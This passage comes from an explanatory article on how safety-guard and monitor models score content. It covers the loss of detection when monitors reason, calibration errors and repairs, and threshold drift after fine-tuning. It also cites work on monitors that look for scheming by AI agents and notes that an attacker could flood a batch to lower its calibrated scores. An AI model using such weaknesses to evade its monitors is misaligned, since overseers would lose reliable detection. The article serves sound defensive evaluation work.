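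The results for individual test sets suggest that ties are only part of the problem. With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier flagged 88.4% of the harmful messages in ToxicChat and 6.7% of the benign ones. If its scores ranked the flagged messages at random, cutting the false positive rate to 1% would leave a detection rate of about 13%. The actual detection rate was 27.3%, so the scores still carried some information about which flagged messages were harmful. On HarmBench, a set of replies to harmful requests, the classifier caught 89.0% of harmful replies at the default threshold but none at a 1% false positive rate, because some safe replies scored as high as or higher than practically every harmful one.

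### Recovering some of the lost detection

A simple remedy is to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. When several cases score 1.00 with reasoning, the average ranks them by their scores without it. A case that scores 0.7 without reasoning averages 0.85, and one that scores 0.3 averages 0.65. This adds little computation if the monitor already reasons, because the score without reasoning needs only one more token.

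Chegini and colleagues present averaging mainly as a way to improve hallucination detection. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, QwQ-32B detected 26.6% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average, all at a false positive rate of 1%. They also tried averaging on the safety tests with five general-purpose models. It kept the detection rate within about three points of the rate without reasoning, and accuracy was usually slightly higher. Averaging therefore seems to protect a safety monitor from the damage reasoning does, without helping it detect much more. They didn't test averaging on the fine-tuned safety classifier, which had lost the most from reasoning.

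Telling the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain raised detection with reasoning on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The models still did better overall without reasoning.

### Does the reasoning change the verdict?

If a guard's reasoning only justifies a verdict it would have given anyway, it adds delay and reduces detection without any benefit. Na (2026) tested this in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* by training the same small Llama model in two ways on 127,465 examples. The version trained to write its reasoning before the verdict had an F1 score of 81.35, averaged over three training runs, and the version trained to write only the verdict had 81.42. In a similar test with a T5 model, the version without reasoning scored seven points higher.

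Na also had a reasoning guard write new reasoning for the same inputs several times. The majority verdict differed from the original on only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier that read the guard's internal state gave nearly the same probability of harm, about 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the verdict is usually fixed before the guard starts to write.

The paper's guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters and outputs a score directly. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 44.8% of harmful cases, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard about three times its size. Na notes that rescaling the scores can't remove this gap, because it doesn't change their order. The two guards are different kinds of model, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. But Chegini and colleagues also found a large gap (40.0% against 13.8%) when they compared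 versions of one Llama model.

In a second study, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) extends the comparison to guards that also read images. Na found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Two independently written reasoning texts led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, and longer reasoning was no more likely to be right.

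Stable verdicts don't prove that the reasoning is useless, though. Someone who works out a long multiplication five times may get the same answer every time and still need the working. A better test compares the same model's verdicts with and without reasoning.

In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained AdaGuard, a guard for the bank Capital One. It checks a request against a list of policies and reasons only about the policies it predicts to be difficult. During training, the researchers also sampled a verdict without reasoning for each of these policies and compared the two. By the end of training, reasoning had corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the guard used it and replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one in about 17%.

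On hard cases, the reasoning changed about 40% of verdicts, for a net gain of only six points. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since a hard case can get different verdicts on two runs even without reasoning. The low rates Na measured come from standard moderation tests, where most cases may be too easy for reasoning to make much difference.

### Where reasoning is worth its cost

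Reasoning helps most when the answer takes several steps to work out. One of the hallucination tests that Chegini and colleagues used, FinanceBench, consists of questions about financial documents. At a false positive rate of 5%, QwQ-32B detected 53.4% of the test's unsupported answers with reasoning and 19.0% without. Na also expects reasoning to help with policies that combine several rules or require looking something up, but considers the usual safety benchmarks too simple for reasoning to help.

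On CovidQA, reasoning helped some models even at a false positive rate of 1%. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers at the default threshold, so a stricter threshold had few confident errors to exclude. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model also improved a great deal. But Lynx 8B, the specialised detector, did worse with reasoning (57.4%) than without it (68.8%), so an operator can't choose a mode from the type of question alone.

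The way a model reasons may also affect its scores. Müller and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models considered several options in their reasoning and kept their probabilities spread out. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and their probabilities became polarised. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the training methods. Weighing alternatives doesn't fully protect a monitor, since the DeepSeek model that Chegini and colleagues tested still lost nearly half of its detection on the safety tests.

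Written reasoning also gives a reviewer something to read when a user appeals a block. Na accepts this benefit but suggests producing an explanation only when someone asks for one. An explanation written afterwards may not reflect what caused the flag, but neither may the original reasoning if the guard's verdict was already fixed before the reasoning began.

Reasoning also takes time, which matters especially for a guard that checks replies while the user waits. In Na's second study, the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict. ResponseGuard, the alternative that study proposes, took 68 milliseconds and had a slightly higher F1 on replies (77.3 against 76.6). It is fast enough to check a reply after every sentence, and it stopped 95% of harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of benign ones. The reasoning guard had a higher F1 on users' prompts (78.7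 against 75.9), mostly because of two sets of images.

Selective reasoning, in which the model decides when to reason, is meant to keep the benefits of reasoning while using fewer tokens and less time. AdaGuard's average F1 was 89.3 when it never reasoned, 89.7 when it always reasoned and 90.3 when it reasoned selectively. Selective reasoning used about a third fewer tokens than always reasoning and took an average of 7.5 seconds, compared with 11.6 seconds for always reasoning and 2.6 seconds for never reasoning. Before the final stage of training, switching reasoning on raised F1 by seven to nine points on hard policies and made little difference on easy ones.

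More reasoning doesn't always improve a monitor's verdicts. In the same tests, the average F1 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard fell from 90.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 82.0 at its highest, while the time per verdict rose from 8 to 63 seconds.

These F1 figures all come from written verdicts, so they don't show whether selective reasoning avoids the loss of detection at low false positive rates. Selective reasoning may also make a threshold harder to set. A guard that reasons about only some cases produces two kinds of score, and a score of 0.95 may be strong evidence without reasoning but ordinary after it. An operator would probably need a separate threshold for each kind.

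### Confidence stated in words

When a service doesn't return token probabilities, the obvious substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B to give a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared the stated confidence with the token probabilities from the same prompt. The table gives the average detection rate on the safety tests at a false positive rate of 1%.

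| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token scores and stated confidence ranked cases in much the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders agree completely, was 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Stated confidence does badly at a 1% false positive rate, mainly because models tend to give round numbers, which create ties. Suppose a model never goes above "unsafe, 95", and gives this answer for 60% of attacks and 3% of benign requests. A threshold of 95 then gives a false positive rate of 3%, and any higher threshold catches nothing. The token scores for the same cases might be 0.951, 0.957 and 0.962, so a threshold can be set between them.

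Without reasoning, stated confidence detected nothing on five of the nine safety tests, including XSTest, where token probabilities detected 94.9% of harmful replies. Reasoning made stated confidence slightly better at detection and token probabilities much worse, so the two performed similarly, with stated confidence ahead on three of the nine tests. If a monitor has to reason, its operator therefore loses little by relying on stated confidence. An operator who can read token probabilities should first try switching the reasoning off.

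Müller and colleagues found that models answering science and mathematics questions also gave the same few confidence values repeatedly, most of them high. Among models trained to follow instructions but not to reason, stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

### Grades and repeated verdicts

A monitor can also be asked to rate how suspicious a case is, instead of giving a verdict and a confidence. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built monitors that read records of AI agents at work and look for scheming, or covertly pursuing a harmful goal. They compared answer formats using the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%, scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.1. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor, a yes/no verdict got 0.269 and a grade from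 1 to 10 got 0.905. A scale from 1 to 100 did about as well, but they kept the shorter one because models tend to use only multiples of 5 on the longer one.

Part of this gap comes from the measure. As *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes, a yes/no verdict throws away most of the information about how cases rank. It leaves a single operating point, which straight lines connect to the corners of the graph. A yes/no monitor that caught 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 30% would get only 0.30 on this measure, although it might suit an operator who could tolerate that many false alarms. Grades are valuable because they offer other operating points, but a scale from 1 to 10 has at most ten useful thresholds, which may be too few for a false positive rate of 1%.

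The operator can also ask for a verdict several times and use the share of "unsafe" answers as the score. With k verdicts, this share can take only k + 1 values. Five verdicts give 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the strictest threshold flags a request only if all five are "unsafe". If more than 1% of benign requests get five "unsafe" verdicts, no threshold can bring the false positive rate down to 1%. A request that the monitor calls unsafe in 97% of runs and one that it calls unsafe in 99.9% will usually tie, because both are likely to get five "unsafe" verdicts.

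With only five verdicts, chance also has a large effect on the score. A request that the monitor calls unsafe in 30% of runs has a 17% chance of scoring 0 and a 16% chance of scoring 0.6 or more. More runs reduce both problems, but the computation needed grows in proportion. When Storf and colleagues averaged five yes/no verdicts, the result rose from 0.269 to 0.495, still far below that of a single grade from 1 to 10. If token probabilities are available, averaging the scores from several runs is better than counting verdicts, because it keeps any remaining differences between scores.

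Repeated sampling works only if the runs disagree when the model is unsure. They did on science and mathematics questions, where agreement among ten answers was the most reliable measure of confidence that Müller and colleagues tested. The method still fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

A guard's verdict may change too rarely between runs for repeated runs to help. In Na's second study, two runs of the reasoning guard gave different verdicts in only 2.5% of text cases. If every uncertain case were evenly split between "safe" and "unsafe", only 5% of cases would be uncertain. Running such a guard five times would still give most requests a score of exactly 0 or 1.

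## Does a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance of harm?

A score of 0.9 means the guard has a 90% chance of writing "unsafe" rather than "safe". This is not necessarily the chance that the case is harmful, because guards make mistakes. A monitor is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of harm, so that 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are harmful, and 20% of those it scores at 0.2. Most guard models are not calibrated. How much that matters depends on how the operator uses the scores.

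### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Most studies of guards compute it from the guard's confidence in its own verdict, which is the higher of the two label probabilities. A score of 0.9 is a confidence of 0.9 in "unsafe", and a score of 0.1 is a confidence of 0.9 in "safe". Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

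ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts, which fall into three bins.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 10 | 0.60 | 6 (60%) | 0.00 |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 20 | 0.75 | 13 (65%) | 0.10 |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 70 | 0.97 | 56 (80%) | 0.17 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.17, or about 0.14. This guard is overconfident because it assigns most of its verdicts a confidence near 1, but a fifth of those verdicts are wrong.

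Even an ECE of zero doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm. Suppose a guard gives 50 "unsafe" and 50 "safe" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.9. If 40 of the "unsafe" verdicts and all of the "safe" ones are correct, 90% are correct overall and the ECE is zero. But only 80% of the cases it called "unsafe" are harmful.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the monitor's score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a benign one. It doesn't require bins, and lower is better. A monitor score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the case is harmful and 0.81 if it is benign. A monitor that always gives 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25.

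### Calibration and ranking

A monitor can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If 5% of requests are harmful and the monitor gives every request a score of 0.05, its scores match the frequencies, but no threshold can separate harmful requests from benign ones. Its Brier score is 0.0475, which looks excellent unless the reader knows how rare harmful requests are. A monitor can also be miscalibrated and still rank requests well. Halving all the scores of a calibrated monitor makes them understate the chance of harm but doesn't change the ranking.

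Real models show both patterns. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had almost the lowest calibration error (12.7%), yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) describes the opposite problem in models that judge images and text together. On one benchmark, ten of fourteen models ranked dangerous scenes better than they labelled them.

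Hu also asked each model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For every model, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities but worse at separating correct verdicts from mistakes. Stated confidence can therefore be roughly right on average and still work badly at a strict threshold, as it did for Chegini and colleagues.

### How well calibrated are guard models?

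Liu, Huang and colleagues made the first systematic study of this question in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024, revised 2025). They tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks and computed the scores from the label tokens. Six of the guards tended to be overconfident. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for example, gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% on replies (MD-Judge). The highest averages were about 28% for both prompts and replies.

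The averages for prompts don't measure calibration alone, because two of the seven prompt sets contain only harmful prompts. Every prompt that scores 0.9 in those sets is harmful, so even a guard that is well calibrated on mixed data would look underconfident. A guard that called everything unsafe with full confidence would have no calibration error there. Llama Guard's error was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data, which has both harmful and harmless prompts, and 68.1% on HarmBench's prompts, which are all harmful.

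Liu and colleagues also tested the guards on jailbreaks, where WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. They reasonably treat this error as a sign of unreliable confidence, but overconfidence can't be the main cause. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfident mistakes can add at most about 13 points to the error. If both figures are right, the rest must come from verdicts that were correct more often than their confidence implied. An operator who raised the threshold to 0.9 could then miss many attacks that the guard catches at 0.5.

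Calibration also varied with the chatbot whose replies the guard judged. Llama Guard's calibration error was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's replies work poorly on another's, and Llama Guard was trained on replies from Meta's own models. However, each group had only 33 to 69 replies, spread over 15 bins, and small samples inflate the calibration error. The 39-point gap is probably too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences could be noise.

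*Safety Reconstructed*, the paper that introduced LLaDA-Guard, has newer figures for 13 guards, averaged over seven test sets. The table shows six of these guards. The last column is the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes most.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
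| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 0.207 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard scores best of all 13 on every measure. One of the seven sets contains only harmless prompts, but LLaDA-Guard still leads without it, with an average ECE of 7.7% against 8.8% for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard, which ranked cases best in the same tests, is less well calibrated. Llama Guard 4 has an ordinary ECE, but its penalty is far worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 0.5 every time. A fairly small number of extremely confident mistakes could explain that.

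Figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same guard. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a calibration error of 28.8% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's moderation data, while *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.5%. Their F1 figures also differ (66% and 79%), so the two teams probably treated the guard's third label, "controversial", differently. *Safety Reconstructed* used the strict setting, which counts "controversial" as unsafe.

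Pham and colleagues found much larger errors when the format of the input changed. The same small Qwen3Guard had errors of 2% to 9% on ordinary prompts and replies but 49% on records of AI agents using tools. All six public guards they tested had an error above 30% on at least one of three unfamiliar test sets. A good result on chat messages is therefore weak evidence that a guard's scores will be reliable on other kinds of input.

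### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature T:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − s)/T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes scores towards the extremes. To choose T, the operator collects labelled cases, records u − s for each, and tries different temperatures. The temperature with the lowest negative log-likelihood fits the labels best, and the operator uses it for all new cases.

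The request from earlier scored 0.18 against a threshold of 0.15. With T = 2, its log-odds go from −1.5 to −0.75, so its score rises to 0.32. The threshold's log-odds go from −1.73 to −0.87, so the threshold rises to 0.30. The monitor still flags the request, and its decisions on all other requests stay the same too, because dividing all the log-odds by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A threshold of 0.5 would stay at 0.5 because its log-odds are zero.

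The operator must convert the threshold along with the scores. If the threshold stayed at 0.15, the monitor would flag every request whose original score was 0.03 or higher.

So for a guard with two labels, one temperature changes what a score means but leaves the achievable operating points unchanged. It can't raise the detection rate at a given false positive rate. (The order can change if there are three or more labels, or if the operator averages several scores after scaling each one.)

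Temperature scaling often works well for correcting the scores themselves. The best temperatures for Hu's six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and they cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdicts. Na reports that a single temperature cut the error from 4.3% to 1.5% for ResponseGuard, the guard that gives a score without reasoning.

These successes depend on labelled cases that resemble the monitor's future inputs. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other benchmarks. The average error on replies fell for eight of the nine guards, mostly by one to three percentage points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident beforehand. The average error on prompts barely changed, except for Llama Guard, where it fell by about two percentage points.

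Scaling worked better when the temperature was fitted on data similar to the test data. On the WildGuard prompts, Llama Guard's error was 28.6% without scaling, 26.0% with the temperature from XSTest and 19.9% with one fitted on only 100 examples from WildGuard's own training data. On the WildGuard replies, the XSTest temperature raised Llama Guard 3's error from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuard temperature lowered it to 8.6%. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also warns that a fitted temperature generalises poorly to other datasets.

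### Repairs without labelled data

Operators often have no labelled examples from their own traffic. Contextual calibration needs only the guard and an empty input:

1. Put a blank, or a phrase such as "N/A", where the request would normally go.
2. Record the probabilities that the guard gives to "safe" and "unsafe".
3. For each real request, divide the two label probabilities by the recorded ones.
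4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the guard gives a blank input 0.8 for "safe" and 0.2 for "unsafe". A request with a score of 0.3 then gets 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 for "unsafe" and 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 for "safe". Dividing each by their sum makes the new "unsafe" score 1.5 / 2.375, or about 0.63. Some versions average several empty inputs. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes one that uses "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string.

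Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model, given an empty input, would assign equal probability to each label. That is reasonable when a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative. But a blank request is harmless, so a good guard should call it safe, and the method treats this correct answer as a bias.

WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199. This would raise a prompt's score from 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's calibration error fell almost to zero on the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data.

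Batch calibration uses real traffic instead of a blank input. The operator collects a batch of unlabelled cases, averages the guard's log-odds over the batch, and subtracts that average from each case's log-odds. If four requests have log-odds of −4, −3, −2 and 1, the average is −2, and the corrected values are −2, −1, 0 and 3. The third request's score rises from 0.12 to 0.50. Liu and colleagues used a version that averages the label probabilities rather than the log-odds, and treated each test set as one batch.

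The table shows average calibration errors from their study, in per cent, for some of the guards.

| Guard | Task | No repair | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | Prompts | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| WildGuard | Prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
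| Aegis Guard (defensive) | Replies | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| WildGuard | Replies | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| MD-Judge | Replies | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for five of six guards, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labelled data is available. That recommendation seems too strong, because two of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, and any shift towards "unsafe" lowers the error on those. Without these two sets, the method helps only two of the six guards. On replies, it made seven of nine guards worse.

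Batch calibration raised the average error on prompts for all six guards. On replies, it lowered the error for five guards and raised it for four. Liu and colleagues suspect that the mix of harmful and benign cases explains these results. The method subtracts the batch average, which works best when harmful and benign cases are about equally common. In a batch of only harmful prompts, this pushes some of them towards "safe", and Llama Guard 3's error on one such set rose from 7.6% to 24.9%. In ToxicChat, where 13% of the prompts are harmful, it pushes benign prompts towards "unsafe", and the error of the more permissive Aegis Guard rose from 8.2% to 27.9%. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* also concludes that a single threshold set without labels fails when the share of harmful cases changes.

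Another drawback is that a request's score depends on the other requests in its batch, as Weng and colleagues point out. This could be a security problem for a monitor, because an attacker who sent a flood of harmful requests would raise the batch average and so lower the score of each one.

As *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) explains, with two labels both methods compare each case's log-odds with a reference point, taken from the empty input or from the batch. This shifts all the log-odds by the same amount, so the order of cases stays the same. Unlike temperature scaling, the shift changes which cases score above 0.5, and therefore the verdicts at the default threshold.

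### More flexible corrections

With labelled data, an operator can also correct the scale and the shift together. Platt scaling does this by multiplying the log-odds by one fitted number and adding another. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can correct errors of almost any shape. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that when a monitor produces only a few different scores, this function becomes a lookup table and allows no new decisions. It can even rule some out, because all the scores on one step become equal.

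More flexible repairs can also fail badly on new kinds of text. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, fitted both methods on data like the classifier's training set and tested them on another domain. The average F1 over the harm categories was about 0.22, compared with 0.60 for thresholds fitted to the new domain. Adding a temperature for each category raised the F1 further, to 0.70. A temperature can't create new operating points within a category, so this gain probably came from a better choice of thresholds. For example, a search that tries only round numbers can miss the best threshold when most scores are close to zero or one.

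### Training for calibrated scores

Another approach is to build calibration into training. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a conversation and an agent's log. While training their guard, they compared its confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gave to the correct label on the other versions. They penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a confident mistake can let harm through, while an uncertain case can go to a reviewer.

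On the three unfamiliar test sets, the resulting guard had an average calibration error of 7.9%, compared with about 30% for the same guard without this part of the training. Adjusting the latter guard's scores afterwards reduced its error to 18.5% with temperature scaling, 15.3% with contextual calibration and 10.3% with Thermometer, which trains a small extra model to predict a suitable temperature. F1 was about the same in every case, so the scores became better calibrated without much change in the quality of the verdicts.

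Training guard models to treat paraphrases alike also seems to improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that this training cut the calibration error of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40% on one benchmark, though the larger Llama Guard 3 still had an error of about 23% afterward.

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to directly estimate the chance that a chatbot's finished reply will be unsafe, based on how the reply begins. The same opening words can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer, so a "safe" or "unsafe" label does not suit this task.

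To create ProbGuard's training targets, Huang and colleagues stopped a chatbot after 5 to 15 tokens and had it finish the reply 16 times. A separate model judged whether each reply was safe. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 0.25. ProbGuard learned to predict this number from the user's prompt and the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step of the chatbot's reply. Its input therefore includes information about words the chatbot might have written as well as those it did write.

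Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods on replies from three chatbots to prompts from three datasets. After ten tokens, ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, ProbGuard had a Brier score of 0.014 and an ECE of 2.5%. The best alternative, a version of Qwen3Guard that reads replies as they appear, scored 0.115 and 9.8%.

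The comparison favours ProbGuard, though, because the researchers measured every method against the share of unsafe continuations, which only ProbGuard had learned to predict. A guard that rates a dangerous request as unsafe is counted as wrong if the chatbot nearly always refuses it. The share is also an estimate, and any mistakes by the judging model affect it. Estimates based on 16 continuations typically differed by 0.07 from those based on 128.

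Most of the improvement seems to come from the training target rather than the extra token probabilities. A version of ProbGuard that read only the chosen tokens had a Brier score of 0.016 and a slightly better ECE (1.8%) in the same Qwen3-8B test. The probabilities helped more when the chatbot was Llama 3.

ProbGuard also stopped jailbreaks early. After ten tokens, it cut the success rate of six kinds of attack on Qwen3-8B to 1% or less, from averages of 54% and 38% on two sets of prompts. All the prompts were harmful, so the test could not measure false positives, and a monitor that stopped every reply would have scored even better.

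### When an operator needs calibrated scores

Calibration matters when someone uses the number itself. An operator who weighs missing an attack against blocking a user has to know how likely harm is at a given score. The scores also need to be corrected for the base rate of harm in real traffic, which is usually far lower than in benchmarks such as Hu's.

Calibration also matters when combining monitors. Suppose one monitor gives a score of 0.99 to cases that are harmful 70% of the time, and another gives 0.80 to cases that are harmful 80% of the time. A system that acts on the higher score will rely on the wrong monitor. Calibrating each monitor first puts their scores on the same scale.

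The same problem arises when a new version of a monitor replaces an old one. If the new version is less confident, a score of 0.7 may now represent the risk that 0.9 used to, and the number of requests scoring above 0.9 will fall even though the traffic is no safer. Calibrating both versions makes these counts easier to compare. The threshold still needs rechecking, because two calibrated monitors can have different false positive rates at the same threshold.

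A raw score is enough when the operator only wants to limit false alarms. To allow a false positive rate of 1%, the operator can score 10,000 benign requests and set the threshold so that it flags the 100 highest. If that threshold is 0.97, it makes no difference whether 97% of the cases at that score are harmful. *ConformalGuard* points out that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression guarantees any particular false positive rate, so calibrating the scores would not replace this step. Reviewers who have time for 200 cases a day don't need calibration either, because they can take the 200 with the highest scores.

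## Why does fine-tuning a monitor upset its thresholds?

Developers often fine-tune a monitor (train it further on labelled examples) to cover a new policy, language or kind of attack. Afterwards, a score of 0.9 may no longer mean what it did, even though the threshold is still 0.9. This change is called calibration drift. New prompts and new traffic can also cause it, but fine-tuning tends to cause it even when nothing else changes.

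### Why training keeps widening the gap

A training example for a guard usually has a hard label, which is either "safe" or "unsafe" with nothing in between. Training adjusts the guard to reduce a penalty, the negative log-likelihood of the correct label. If g is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one, the penalty is:

penalty = log(1 + e^−g)

The verdict is right as soon as the gap g is above zero, but the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens. It is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. The penalty never reaches zero, so training always rewards a slightly wider gap.

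Mistakes normally limit this, because a wide gap in the wrong direction incurs a large penalty. Suppose a guard has a gap of 2 between the labels on every text, which is a confidence of 0.88, and is right on 88% of new texts. Doubling all the gaps would raise its average penalty on those texts from 0.37 to 0.50. But after several passes through the training examples, the guard may get nearly all of them right. On those examples, the same doubling would cut the average penalty from 0.13 to 0.02. Training therefore pushes the guard towards more confidence than its accuracy on new texts justifies.

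Fine-tuning can also move all the scores in one direction. For example, a guard trained mostly on harmful texts will tend to give "unsafe" higher scores.

### The same order but different flags

Suppose fine-tuning doubles every log-odds value and adds 0.5. The monitor's threshold was 0.9 before the update.

| | Old score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.19 | 0.23 |
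| Harmless but suspicious request | 0.73 | 0.99 | 2.49 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 0.90 | 2.20 | 4.89 | 0.993 |
| Attack | 0.95 | 2.94 | 6.39 | 0.998 |

The suspicious request moves from 0.73 to 0.92. If the operator leaves the threshold at 0.9, the monitor now blocks every case that used to score 0.70 or more, including this request. The order of the cases hasn't changed, so a threshold of 0.993 would flag the same cases as before. A second round of training with the same effect would move the equivalent threshold to 0.99997.

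A developer who compares the two versions by AUROC won't notice the problem, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. Public reports on the underlying model are unlikely to help either. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in such reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3. Anyone who builds a monitor on a new version of such a model will probably have to measure the change themselves.

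### Stretching, reordering and saturation

In the example, fine-tuning only stretched and shifted the scores. This is the easiest change to deal with because the order of the cases stays the same, so the operator only needs a new threshold. Finding it doesn't require labelled cases. The operator can score a sample with the fine-tuned monitor and pick the threshold that flags as many cases as the old monitor did at the old threshold. Since the order is unchanged, they will be the same cases.

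Fine-tuning can also change the order in which the monitor ranks inputs. Suppose the old version gave an attack 0.80 and a nurse's question about overdoses 0.60, and the new version gives them 0.85 and 0.95. With the old version, any threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 caught the attack and let the question through. No threshold does both with the new version. The ROC curve has changed, and the operator needs fresh labelled cases to measure the new one. The new curve may be better, since developers usually fine-tune a monitor to improve it.

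Saturation occurs when cases that used to have different scores all get the same extreme score. For example, the old version might give two requests 0.93 and 0.98, and the new one might give both 1.00. As with the ties that reasoning produces, rescaling can't separate the requests if their log-odds are equal too. The operator then needs the old version, different training or a second source of scores.

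To tell these changes apart, one can run both versions on the same texts and plot the new log-odds against the old. If the points lie on a rising line, straight or curved, the order is unchanged. Scattered points mean the order has changed, and a flat stretch means cases have become tied. The plot doesn't need labels, but without them it can't show whether a new order is better than the old.

### Evidence from monitors

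The most direct evidence comes from Chegini and colleagues, who compared detectors fine-tuned from a Llama model with the original model. The table shows average detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Task | Mode | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No reasoning | 31.8% | 40.0% |
| Safety | Reasoning | 29.5% | 13.8% |
| Hallucination | No reasoning | 29.0% | 46.5% |
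| Hallucination | Reasoning | 20.9% | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning for safety raised detection by 8.2 percentage points when the monitor answered without reasoning and lowered it by 15.7 points when it reasoned first. The comparison set a new threshold for each version of the monitor, with and without reasoning, so stretching or shifting the scores couldn't have caused either change. The training must have changed the order of the cases when ranked by score, or given some of them tied scores.

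Accuracy at the default threshold changed in the opposite direction, falling by 3.1 points for the monitor without reasoning and rising by 2.9 points for the monitor with reasoning. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that fine-tuning helped the reasoning monitor and harmed the other.

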